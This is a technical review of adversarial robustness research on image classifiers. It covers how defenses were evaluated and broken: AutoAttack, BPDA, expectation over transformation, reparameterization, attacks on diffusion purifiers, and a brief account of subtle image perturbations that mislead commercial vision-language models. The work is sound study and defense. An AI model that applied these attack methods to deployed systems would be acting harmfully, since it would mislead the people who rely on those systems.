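Two of them use Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack. The constant step size in ordinary PGD is either too large to settle on a maximum or too small to explore the whole budget. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress eight times in a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD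 beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

The first Auto-PGD attack maximizes cross-entropy. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (logits are a network's raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If a picture of a frog scores 5 for frog, 3 for ship and 1 for deer, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so inflating a network's scores can't make the gradients of this loss vanish. The loss is positive only when the answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10.

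The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves toward it. Croce and Hein included it partly because it can work on networks whose gradients mislead PGD. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and uses the network's scores to decide which to keep.

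On the two original networks, the attacks left these accuracies (in percent):

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 90.57 |
| Auto-PGD, difference of logits ratio | 44.28 | 90.57 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 93.69 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 88.56 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 88.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point and all do much better than random search, as one would expect if the network's gradients point toward its adversarial examples. On MNIST, random search does better by two points, a sign of mild gradient masking. The cause may be the thresholding filters in the network's first layer. Plain PGD also overcomes this masking, but only with a great many restarts.

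### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defenses that use randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported in 48 cases, and more than 10 points lower in 13 of them. In the remaining case, it was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which was obtained with 180 restarts.

The table below includes the original networks and some of their best-known descendants. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), changes the training loss. The early-stopping network comes from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice and colleagues, 2020). CIFAR-100 is a dataset of equally small photographs in 100 classes. All figures are percentages.

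| Network | Clean | Claimed robust | AutoAttack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 88.50 | 1.12 |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| Pre-training on other images, CIFAR-10 | 87.11 | 57.4 | 54.92 | 2.48 |
| Early stopping, CIFAR-10 | 85.34 | 58 | 53.42 | 4.58 |
| Extra unlabeled images, CIFAR-10 | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |
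| Early stopping, CIFAR-100 | 53.83 | 28.1 | 18.95 | 9.15 |

The five CIFAR-10 networks lost between 4% and 8% of the robust accuracy their papers had claimed. Their ranking stayed nearly the same, though the network that used pre-training overtook the one that used early stopping. Subtracting three or four percentage points from each claimed accuracy would have given roughly the right figure.

That rule would have failed on CIFAR-100, where the early-stopping network lost about a third of its claimed accuracy (nine points out of 28), too much to call erosion. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a PGD-trained network lost 5.78 points from its claimed accuracy of 33.38%. Adversarial training therefore has its best record on the dataset where researchers have studied it most, though some variants lost more than 20 points even there.

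TRADES also shows that a long attack isn't necessarily thorough. On MNIST, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports 96.07% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 95.60% under 1,000 steps. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another 2.79 points, and Square Attack alone could have caused nearly all of that drop.

### What raised robust accuracy after 2017

PGD training asks for one thing, the correct answer on the attacked image. TRADES asks for the correct answer on the clean image and for similar outputs on the clean and attacked versions:

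$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The inner search looks for the change that moves the output the most, without using the label. $\beta$ is the weight on this second term. As *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) explains, raising $\beta$ makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images.

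Raising $\beta$ makes TRADES favor networks whose output changes less under attack, even if they are less confident on clean images. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, while a less confident network gives 0.7 and 0.6. PGD training scores them equally, because it uses only the attacked image, where both have a loss of 0.51. Under TRADES with $\beta=1$, the more confident network has a slightly lower loss, 0.33 against 0.38. With $\beta=6$, its loss rises to 1.46, while the less confident network's rises only to 0.49. On CIFAR-10, a TRADES network with $\beta=1$ had 88.64% clean accuracy, compared with 84.92% for the more robust network in the table above, which used $\beta=6$.

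Rice and colleagues got about the same gain by stopping training early. In ordinary training, running for longer usually does little harm to accuracy on new images. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. To avoid it, they tested the network on held-out images during training and kept the version that did best under attack. This brought plain PGD training to 53.42%, against 53.08% for TRADES, though the PGD network was twice as wide.

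The inner search may not need to find the worst change either. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* proposes "friendly" adversarial training, in which the attack stops soon after it fools the network. The paper plots the outputs of a network's middle layers for pictures of deer, horses and trucks. The three classes overlap under full-strength PGD but mostly stay apart under the milder attack. A network from this paper has 53.51% robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES.

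More training images should help a network that overfits, and adding them turned out to be the largest source of improvement. The extra images can be unlabeled photographs that an ordinary classifier then labels, or new images produced by a generative model. RobustBench tracks the gains. Its networks are mostly WideResNets, for which "28-10" means 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design.

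| What was new | WideResNet | Added images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017) | 34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES loss (2019) | 34-10 | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Early stopping (2020) | 34-20 | None | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| Unlabeled photographs (2019) | 28-10 | 500,000 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Generated images (2021) | 28-10 | 1 million | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| More generated images (2021) | 28-10 | 100 million | 87.50 | 63.38 |
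| A better image generator (2023) | 28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| A larger network (2023) | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Scaling study (2024) | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Four of these rows use the same architecture, so they can be compared fairly cleanly. Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 100 million added less than three points. Switching to a better generator then added almost four more with a fifth as many images, so image quality seems to matter at least as much as quantity.

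Roughly nine of the 29.7 points gained since 2017 came with the new loss and early stopping, fourteen with added data, and six with larger networks trained on still more images. The split is approximate because most papers changed several things at once. But the best RobustBench network trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, which suggests that the method would have stopped improving years ago without added data.

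The last row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who measured how robustness grows with network size, amount of data and quality of generated images. They predicted that robustness would level off at about 90%, and that it would be impractical to get far beyond their own result by scale alone. People also did worse on the images that fooled the network, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show. Part of the remaining gap may therefore be impossible to close at this budget.

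### The leading networks in 2026

In April 2026, the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still had the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard, at 73.71%, when each entry was scored by the strongest known attack against it. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to this network to remove small variations in its internal values, scored higher under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%. A later attack lowered that figure to 73.10% by replacing the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

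The same thing happened with two other entries. MeanSparse on a different base network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% that the base scores by itself. A defense that adds a neural differential equation to an adversarially trained network fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, below its base's 66.56%. By contrast, where RobustBench gives a second, lower figure for a plain adversarially trained network, the two figures differ by at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack is therefore reliable for evaluating plain adversarial training but not components added afterward.

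Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tried to improve on AutoAttack. Their attacks look for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size. They used 17 networks to decide how much computation to give each attack in a pool, with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly gave more to whichever attack gained the most per unit of computation. They then tested the resulting ensembles on 13 networks not used in the selection.

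At the usual l-infinity budgets, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 of the 30 networks. Its biggest improvement was half a point, or 5 of the 1,000 images in each test. On the 13 new networks it was 0.2 points weaker on average. The set included a CIFAR-10 network with nearly 68% robust accuracy, though not the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. The l-infinity figures therefore seem to be about as low as current gradient attacks can push them. For l2 changes, the ensemble lowered AutoAttack's figures on the new networks by 1.5 points on average.

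Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking could cause all of them to miss adversarial examples. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study was trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its accuracy is provably at least 93.32% under any change of up to 0.3, and AutoAttack reduces it to 93.96%. On this dataset, a method with provable robustness has overtaken the original PGD-trained network.

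### Other norms and unforeseen changes

We can infer little from these results about attackers who use a different kind of change. Scionis and colleagues also tested their networks under the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn 12 of the 3,072 color values from zero to full brightness. Eleven networks trained against l-infinity attacks had 51% to 68% robust accuracy at the budget they had trained for, but only 4% to 15% under the l1 attacks.

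The results for four networks, in percent, show how much depends on the training attack:

| Trained against | l1, budget 12 | l2, budget 0.5 | l-infinity, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 10.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| l2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| l1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| All three | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |

The networks also differ in size and training data, so only large differences are informative. Robustness to l-infinity changes carries over well to l2 changes at this budget, probably because a typical l2 attack also spreads small changes over many pixels. It hardly carries over to l1 attacks, which can concentrate their changes on a few pixels. Training against all three norms removes the worst weakness but considerably reduces l-infinity robustness.

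Even within one norm, adversarial training may not protect against changes much larger than those used in training. When Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network on larger l-infinity changes, its accuracy fell sharply soon after the size passed 0.3, the limit used in training.

The same experiments also suggested that the MNIST network was robust to l2 changes of up to 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white or to change all 784 by 0.16. This is the one claim about the original networks that clearly failed, and Mądry and colleagues later withdrew it. Schott and colleagues (2018) attacked the network with methods that don't need gradients and found that much smaller l2 changes fooled it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also found that l-infinity training on MNIST masks gradients from l2 attacks. PGD had therefore measured this network's robustness fairly well under the norm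 used in training, but badly under l2. A PGD result for a new norm needs to be checked with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

Attacks don't have to be limited by a norm. MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, including attacks under the three norms and others that stretch the image, move its pixels around, shift its colors or alter its JPEG-compressed data. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate robustness, reports that in the worst case across these attacks, the 16 networks in the original study did worse than random guessing, which would get 10% right. Some of the strengths are severe, so a low worst case is not surprising, but it means that robustness to one set of changes is not general robustness.

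### Clean accuracy and computing cost

PGD training originally lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points. The leading adversarially trained network of 2024 has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on RobustBench. This comparison favors adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network is far larger and learned from 300 million extra images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same extra images, would probably be more accurate than the one on RobustBench.

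Another option is to combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one. MixedNUTS, one such combination on RobustBench, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. On harder datasets, robust networks still lose a lot of accuracy. The ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested classified 63.4% of images correctly without an attack and 27.6% under attack, at a budget of 4/255, which is half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. By 2026, the best ImageNet networks that Scionis and colleagues tested had about 54% robust accuracy at the same budget.

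The leading results also require much more computation. Seven-step PGD already multiplies the computation needed for training by about eight. The computation in a WideResNet grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so the 94-16 network needs about seven times as much per image as the 34-10 network, before counting the extra data. Faster methods exist, but their results are closer to those of 2017, and nobody has found a way to reach 70% with as little computation. One such method, which attacks each training image with a single step from a random start, reaches 43.21% on a much smaller network, almost the same as the original PGD-trained network.

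### Do real attackers keep to a norm budget?

Many security researchers doubt that small-norm robustness matters in practice. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it, put a sticker on it or try different pictures until one works, and none of these methods requires a change that people can't see. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* addressed this concern by proposing a contest in which attackers could submit arbitrary inputs. Its examples include rotated images and ordinary photographs found by guess-and-check.

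On this view, a norm budget is useful mainly as a laboratory test. It gives everyone the same precise problem, and a defense that can't withstand changes of 8 out of 255 is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. The test is therefore much better at showing that a defense is weak than at showing that it is secure.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) accepts that simpler methods have usually been enough for attackers, but argues that vision-language models have changed this. These models answer questions about images, and people now use them to check whether a news photograph is real or to compare products. If an image looks normal to the user but the model interprets it as something else, the user has no reason to distrust the answer. The attacker needs a subtle change because an obvious sticker would give the attack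 away.

Researchers tested six commercial models without access to their weights, using basic techniques that are about ten years old. Where they measured success rates, the attacks worked 22% to 100% of the time. These results answer the objection that no attacker needs subtle changes. They don't justify the specific budget of 8 out of 255, because a user who glances at a photograph may also miss a slight warp or a shift in color, and the l-infinity norm covers neither.

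## How did preprocessing and randomization defenses fail?

Most of these defenses made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They added a step before or inside the classifier, such as JPEG compression, random resizing, or a generative model that redraws the image, and this step made standard gradient attacks fail. Once researchers found a way to get a useful gradient through that step, accuracy usually fell close to that of an undefended network. A few defenses kept some robustness, mostly because an attacker can't predict their random choices.

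The best early evidence comes from Athalye and colleagues' attacks on defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They included every accepted defense that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, not just those that looked weak. Of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, one detects adversarial examples and the other six try to classify them correctly. The table gives the accuracy of those six, in percent, without adversarial training.

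| Defense | Dataset | Under the designers' attack | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60 | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | One-step attacks only | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70 or more | 55 |

Athalye and colleagues traced these failures to three causes: steps without a usable gradient, randomness, and very long chains of computation. They gave a remedy for each.

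### Steps without a usable gradient

The input transformations in the table are five ways of altering an image before it goes into an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Three of them are cropping and rescaling the image, compressing it as a JPEG, and reducing its number of brightness levels. Another, total variance minimization, drops random pixels and fills them back in smoothly. The last, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

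Gradient attacks stall when a defense reduces the number of values a pixel can take. If a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, then 114, 115 and 116 all become 128. Such a small change to the input doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. But if the attacker lowers 115 by 8, to 107, it rounds to 96. The classifier then receives a change of 32, four times what the attacker made. About half of all pixel values are within 8 of a point where the rounding switches, so the attacker can change many pixels this way.

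The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the preprocessing step. Preprocessing is supposed to leave an image looking much the same, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as if it were 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessing $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. When $g$ changes its input too much for this to work, the attacker can still run the real $g$ forward but compute the gradient through any smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with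 a ramp.

The attacker replaces $g$ only when computing the gradient. If the attacker also replaces it when computing the network's answer, the attack targets a different network. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing $g$ in both computations was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

The attacks on JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction used BPDA with the identity shortcut. Against the strongest of the five transformations, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget its designers had considered. The attacks were also targeted, and they always made the network give a particular wrong label chosen at random from the ImageNet classes.

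The designers had credited much of the defense's strength to randomness that an attacker can't see. They told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may hold up better when the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works, which may be true but assumes a weaker attacker.

### Random choices at test time

Random resizing and padding takes a 299-by-299-pixel image, rescales it to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, and places it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 square. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. A change that fools the network for one combination may fail for the next, because every pixel has moved.

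The designers had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which cut accuracy to 32.8% on images the network normally got right. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible.

It turned out to be unnecessary to go through them all. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average over the defense's random choices. If $t$ is a transformation drawn from the defense's distribution $T$, then

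$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

In EOT, the attacker draws a few transformations, averages their gradients, takes a step, then draws new ones. Because the draws keep changing, the attack can't overfit to a fixed handful of transformations the way the designers' version did. EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

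Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the internal values in each layer of the network to zero. It is more likely to keep larger values, and it scales up the ones it keeps. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step, and fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers very close to zero, reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

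EOT takes the attacker more computing time, since ten draws require ten gradients per step. Athalye and colleagues don't count the extra time as robustness. The network still misclassifies an adversarial example that takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

### Very long computations

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both "purify" an image with a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. They are based on the idea that adversarial examples are unusual images, so moving the input to a nearby image that is likely under the model should remove the attack.

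PixelDefend chooses a likely value for each pixel in turn, within a fixed distance of the original value. To compute an exact gradient, an attacker would have to unroll these choices into one very deep network, where gradients tend to vanish or explode. If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.00003 of it is left at the end. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

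PixelDefend's designers claimed 46% accuracy and considered an end-to-end attack impractical because of the defense's deep computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through it. PixelDefend's output resembles its input, so they treated the defense as the identity function on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

Their remedy made for long computations is reparameterization. Instead of searching over images $x$, the attacker searches over some other variable $z$ and sets $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is an easy function to differentiate that produces only images the purifier leaves alone:

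$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for all }z$$

The purifier then drops out of the problem, and the attacker needs the gradient of $f(h(z))$ only.

Defense-GAN looks like an ideal target for this. It uses a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. Given an input, the defense searches for the $z$ whose picture is closest and classifies that picture instead. So the attacker can take $h=G$ and look for a generated picture that is close to the original but gets the wrong label:

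$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong, and $c$ weights that loss against staying close to the original image. The search succeeded for every image and took under a minute each time. The average change had an l2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a network with no defense. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, and a purifier that always found the closest generated picture would pass them to the classifier unchanged.

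But the real Defense-GAN searches by gradient descent from several random starting points and often misses the closest picture. When Athalye and colleagues gave it their adversarial pictures, it replaced them with others that were no longer adversarial, so they switched to BPDA, which fooled the defense on only 45% of images. The largest changes had an l2 length of about 4, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white.

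Defense-GAN kept some of its robustness because its search is imperfect. A better search would bring the purifier closer to its intended design but make it less robust. The remaining 55% accuracy was measured against only one attack, and only on MNIST because the designers had not shown that the method worked on CIFAR-10.

### Warning signs in the original results

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest an attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. One-step attacks might beat attacks with many steps, attacks without access to the weights might beat attacks with it, or random guessing might find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Attacks should also succeed more often when they can make larger changes to the image. If the changes are unlimited, an attack should always succeed, because it can replace a picture of a 7 with a picture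 of a 1.

Defense-GAN's original evaluation used an attack that differentiated through the defense's whole search, with no limit on the size of the change, yet the attack fooled the strongest version of the defense less than 5% of the time. No classifier is that robust to unlimited changes, so the attack must have been broken.

These tests can reveal a flawed evaluation, but passing them doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

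### Defenses with better evaluations

By 2020 researchers knew all of this. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses came with an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did two years later. The thirteen they broke include several detectors. The others mostly change what happens inside the network or combine several predictions:

- **k-Winners-Take-All** keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.
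- **Robust sparse Fourier transform** tries to recover the clean image from a few strong frequencies.
- **Mixup inference** blends the input with other images before classifying it.
- **ME-Net** deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from those left.
- **EMPIR** combines networks that store their numbers at different precisions.
- **Ensemble diversity** trains several networks to disagree in their wrong answers.
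- **Error-correcting codes** combine networks so that one can make up for another's mistake.
- **A replacement for the softmax loss** changes how the network learns to separate the classes.

k-Winners-Take-All is a defense designed to mask gradients. It keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces the values 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50, and *k* is 2. The output is 0.90, 0.51 and 0. If a tiny change to the image lowers the middle value by 0.02, the output jumps to 0.90, 0 and 0.50. With thousands of such jumps, the gradient at a point is almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away. For losses like this, Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying attacks that use only the network's scores or decisions. An attacker can still test nearby images and keep the ones that work, despite the jumps.

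Their attacks needed no new techniques and were always simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers that proposed the defenses. Often the designers of a defense had reused an attack that broke an earlier one without adapting it to their own defense. For mixup inference, the main lesson was to include the blending step in the attack.

Accuracy fell to under 5% for the error-correcting codes but only to about 43% for the network with the replacement loss, which is roughly what plain PGD training gives.

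Tramèr and colleagues allow that some version of the underlying ideas might improve robustness, but nobody had shown an improvement against a strong enough attack.

### Defenses that adapt to each input

A newer group of defenses runs an optimization for every image it classifies, either to clean up the image or adjust the network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine of these on CIFAR-10. It also measured the underlying network without the defense, which turned out to matter most. Accuracies are in percent, and the time column shows how many times longer classification takes than with the underlying network alone.

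| What the defense does | Time | Reported | Re-measured | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes internal values through a differential equation | 2 | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46 | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Shifts the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 8 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Shifts the image until a second network considers it clean | 40 | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
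| Restores structure expected in natural images | 407 | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Corrects internal values layer by layer (budget 2/255) | 59 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Shifts the image until two altered copies get similar outputs | 518 | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Takes one purifying step with a jointly trained network | 4 | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Adds noise and then removes it with a generative model | 176 | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

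The first five defenses start from adversarially trained networks. Their respectable re-measured accuracies come from that training, since none of the defenses beats the network it was built on and four are worse by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The last four start from networks with little or no robustness, and three of them add only four to six points.

The defense that changes an image to raise the network's confidence in its first answer couldn't have worked even in principle, because it leaves that answer the same, right or wrong. Its only effect is to make the network report high confidence almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and stops attacks that rely on it. When Croce and colleagues tried an attack that uses only the final label, accuracy was exactly the same with the defense as without it. Transferring gradient attacks from the underlying network lowered both accuracies to 63.7%.

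Some of the inflated claims arose because the AutoAttack software returns the original image when it fails to fool a network. Several designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying network and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. Because the underlying network was already robust, most of those images were unchanged. For the defense with the differential equation, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. Accuracy was 52.2% when the test used the most damaging changes found, whether or not they had fooled the underlying network.

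The defense that adds noise and removes it with a generative model lost more than half its claimed accuracy, but unlike the other entries, it still raised a network's accuracy from 0.0% to 33.7% without adversarial training. It is also the closest to the purification methods that followed.

### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, proposed in 2022, uses one to clean up images. It first adds noise to the input $x$,

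$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains. Then it removes the noise step by step and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out a small adversarial change while leaving the subject recognizable. Its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a few points above the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

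DiffPure combines two of the problems from 2018. It is random, and computing its gradient through a long chain of steps takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Early evaluations used approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned these evaluations and recommended better ones. Later researchers computed the full gradient by storing the intermediate images and recalculating everything else during the backward pass.

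| Evaluation of DiffPure | Accuracy per purification (%) |
|---|---|
| Original claim | 70.64 |
| *ADBM* | 45.83 |
| *DiffHammer* | 42.54 |
| *DiffBreak* | 48.05 |

The figure from *ADBM* (2024) comes from PGD with the full gradient and many random draws. The classifiers and test images differ somewhat between these studies, so the gaps among the last three rows mean little, but all three figures are more than 20 points below the claim. DiffPure is broken in the sense that its claimed accuracy was far too high, but it still keeps more than 40% accuracy against a single attempt, close to that of the original PGD-trained network.

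Diffusion purification retains considerable robustness, which *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes more to randomness than to the removal of adversarial changes. Its experiments, including some with an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance, indicate that purification has little ability to remove those changes by itself. The randomness mainly keeps the attacker from knowing which direction to perturb the input.

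That kind of protection is weaker if the attacker can try again. If an image fools the defense on 20% of random draws, at least one of ten submissions of that image will succeed with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) therefore also measured how often DiffPure classified an image correctly on all ten draws. Under the paper's attack, it did so for 22.66% of images. That figure is low partly because the test is strict, since DiffPure was correct on all ten draws for only 76.56% of images even without an attack.

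Wang and colleagues also argued that EOT can fail when different draws give conflicting gradients. Suppose that brightening a pixel would fool the classifier on half of the draws, and darkening it would fool the classifier on the other half. The average gradient is then near zero, even though either change would work half the time. Their attack estimates the largest group of draws on which a single change could fool the classifier, and gives the gradients from that group more weight. On DiffPure, it lowered average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for PGD with ordinary averaging.

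Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, disagree about the cause. They found errors in all the earlier code for computing exact gradients. In one case, rounding made the diffusion model use slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. After they fixed the errors, ordinary averaging did about as well as the selective attack on DiffPure and considerably better on GDMP, a similar purifier that uses the original image to guide the denoising. This suggests that software errors caused much of the apparent disagreement between draws, though the evidence comes from only 256 test images.

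Kassis and colleagues also tried a fairer version of the defense, which purifies the image ten times and takes the majority answer. These are their CIFAR-10 results in percent, at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Attack and scoring | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, majority of ten | 72.27 | 53.52 |
| Exact gradients, majority of ten | 39.45 | 16.80 |
| Exact gradients, all ten correct | 17.19 | 7.03 |

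BPDA was enough to defeat PixelDefend, but it works poorly against DiffPure. Testing DiffPure only with BPDA, the standard remedy in 2018, would have overestimated its majority-vote accuracy by more than 30 points.

The worst overestimate involved MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the generation. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but its code computed no meaningful gradient through that guidance. With the gradient restored, majority-vote accuracy fell to 25.78%.

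Kassis and colleagues then attacked the purifiers with smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. This reduced majority-vote accuracy to about 3% or less. The attack doesn't disprove the purifiers' l-infinity claims, because its changes fall outside the l-infinity budget. *TARO* (2026) proposes a new purifier that holds up substantially better under this attack, in a test where a version of DiffPure scores 0.0%. However, TARO's designers ran that test themselves, and MimicDiffusion also looked strong when its designers tested it.

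An attacker may not need to know which purifier is in use. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made adversarial examples on one diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including simple filters and JPEG compression. At a budget of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers were tested with the same classifier, which helps the attacker, but the result still weakens the case for switching between purifiers at random.

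### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. It also trains a separate classifier on each of many internal layers and combines their scores with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents any single layer from dominating the answer. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest score across layers, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class.

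The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. It also offered unusual supporting evidence, which was that attacks on the network changed images in ways people could interpret. For example, an attack toward "cat" added something that looked like a cat. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

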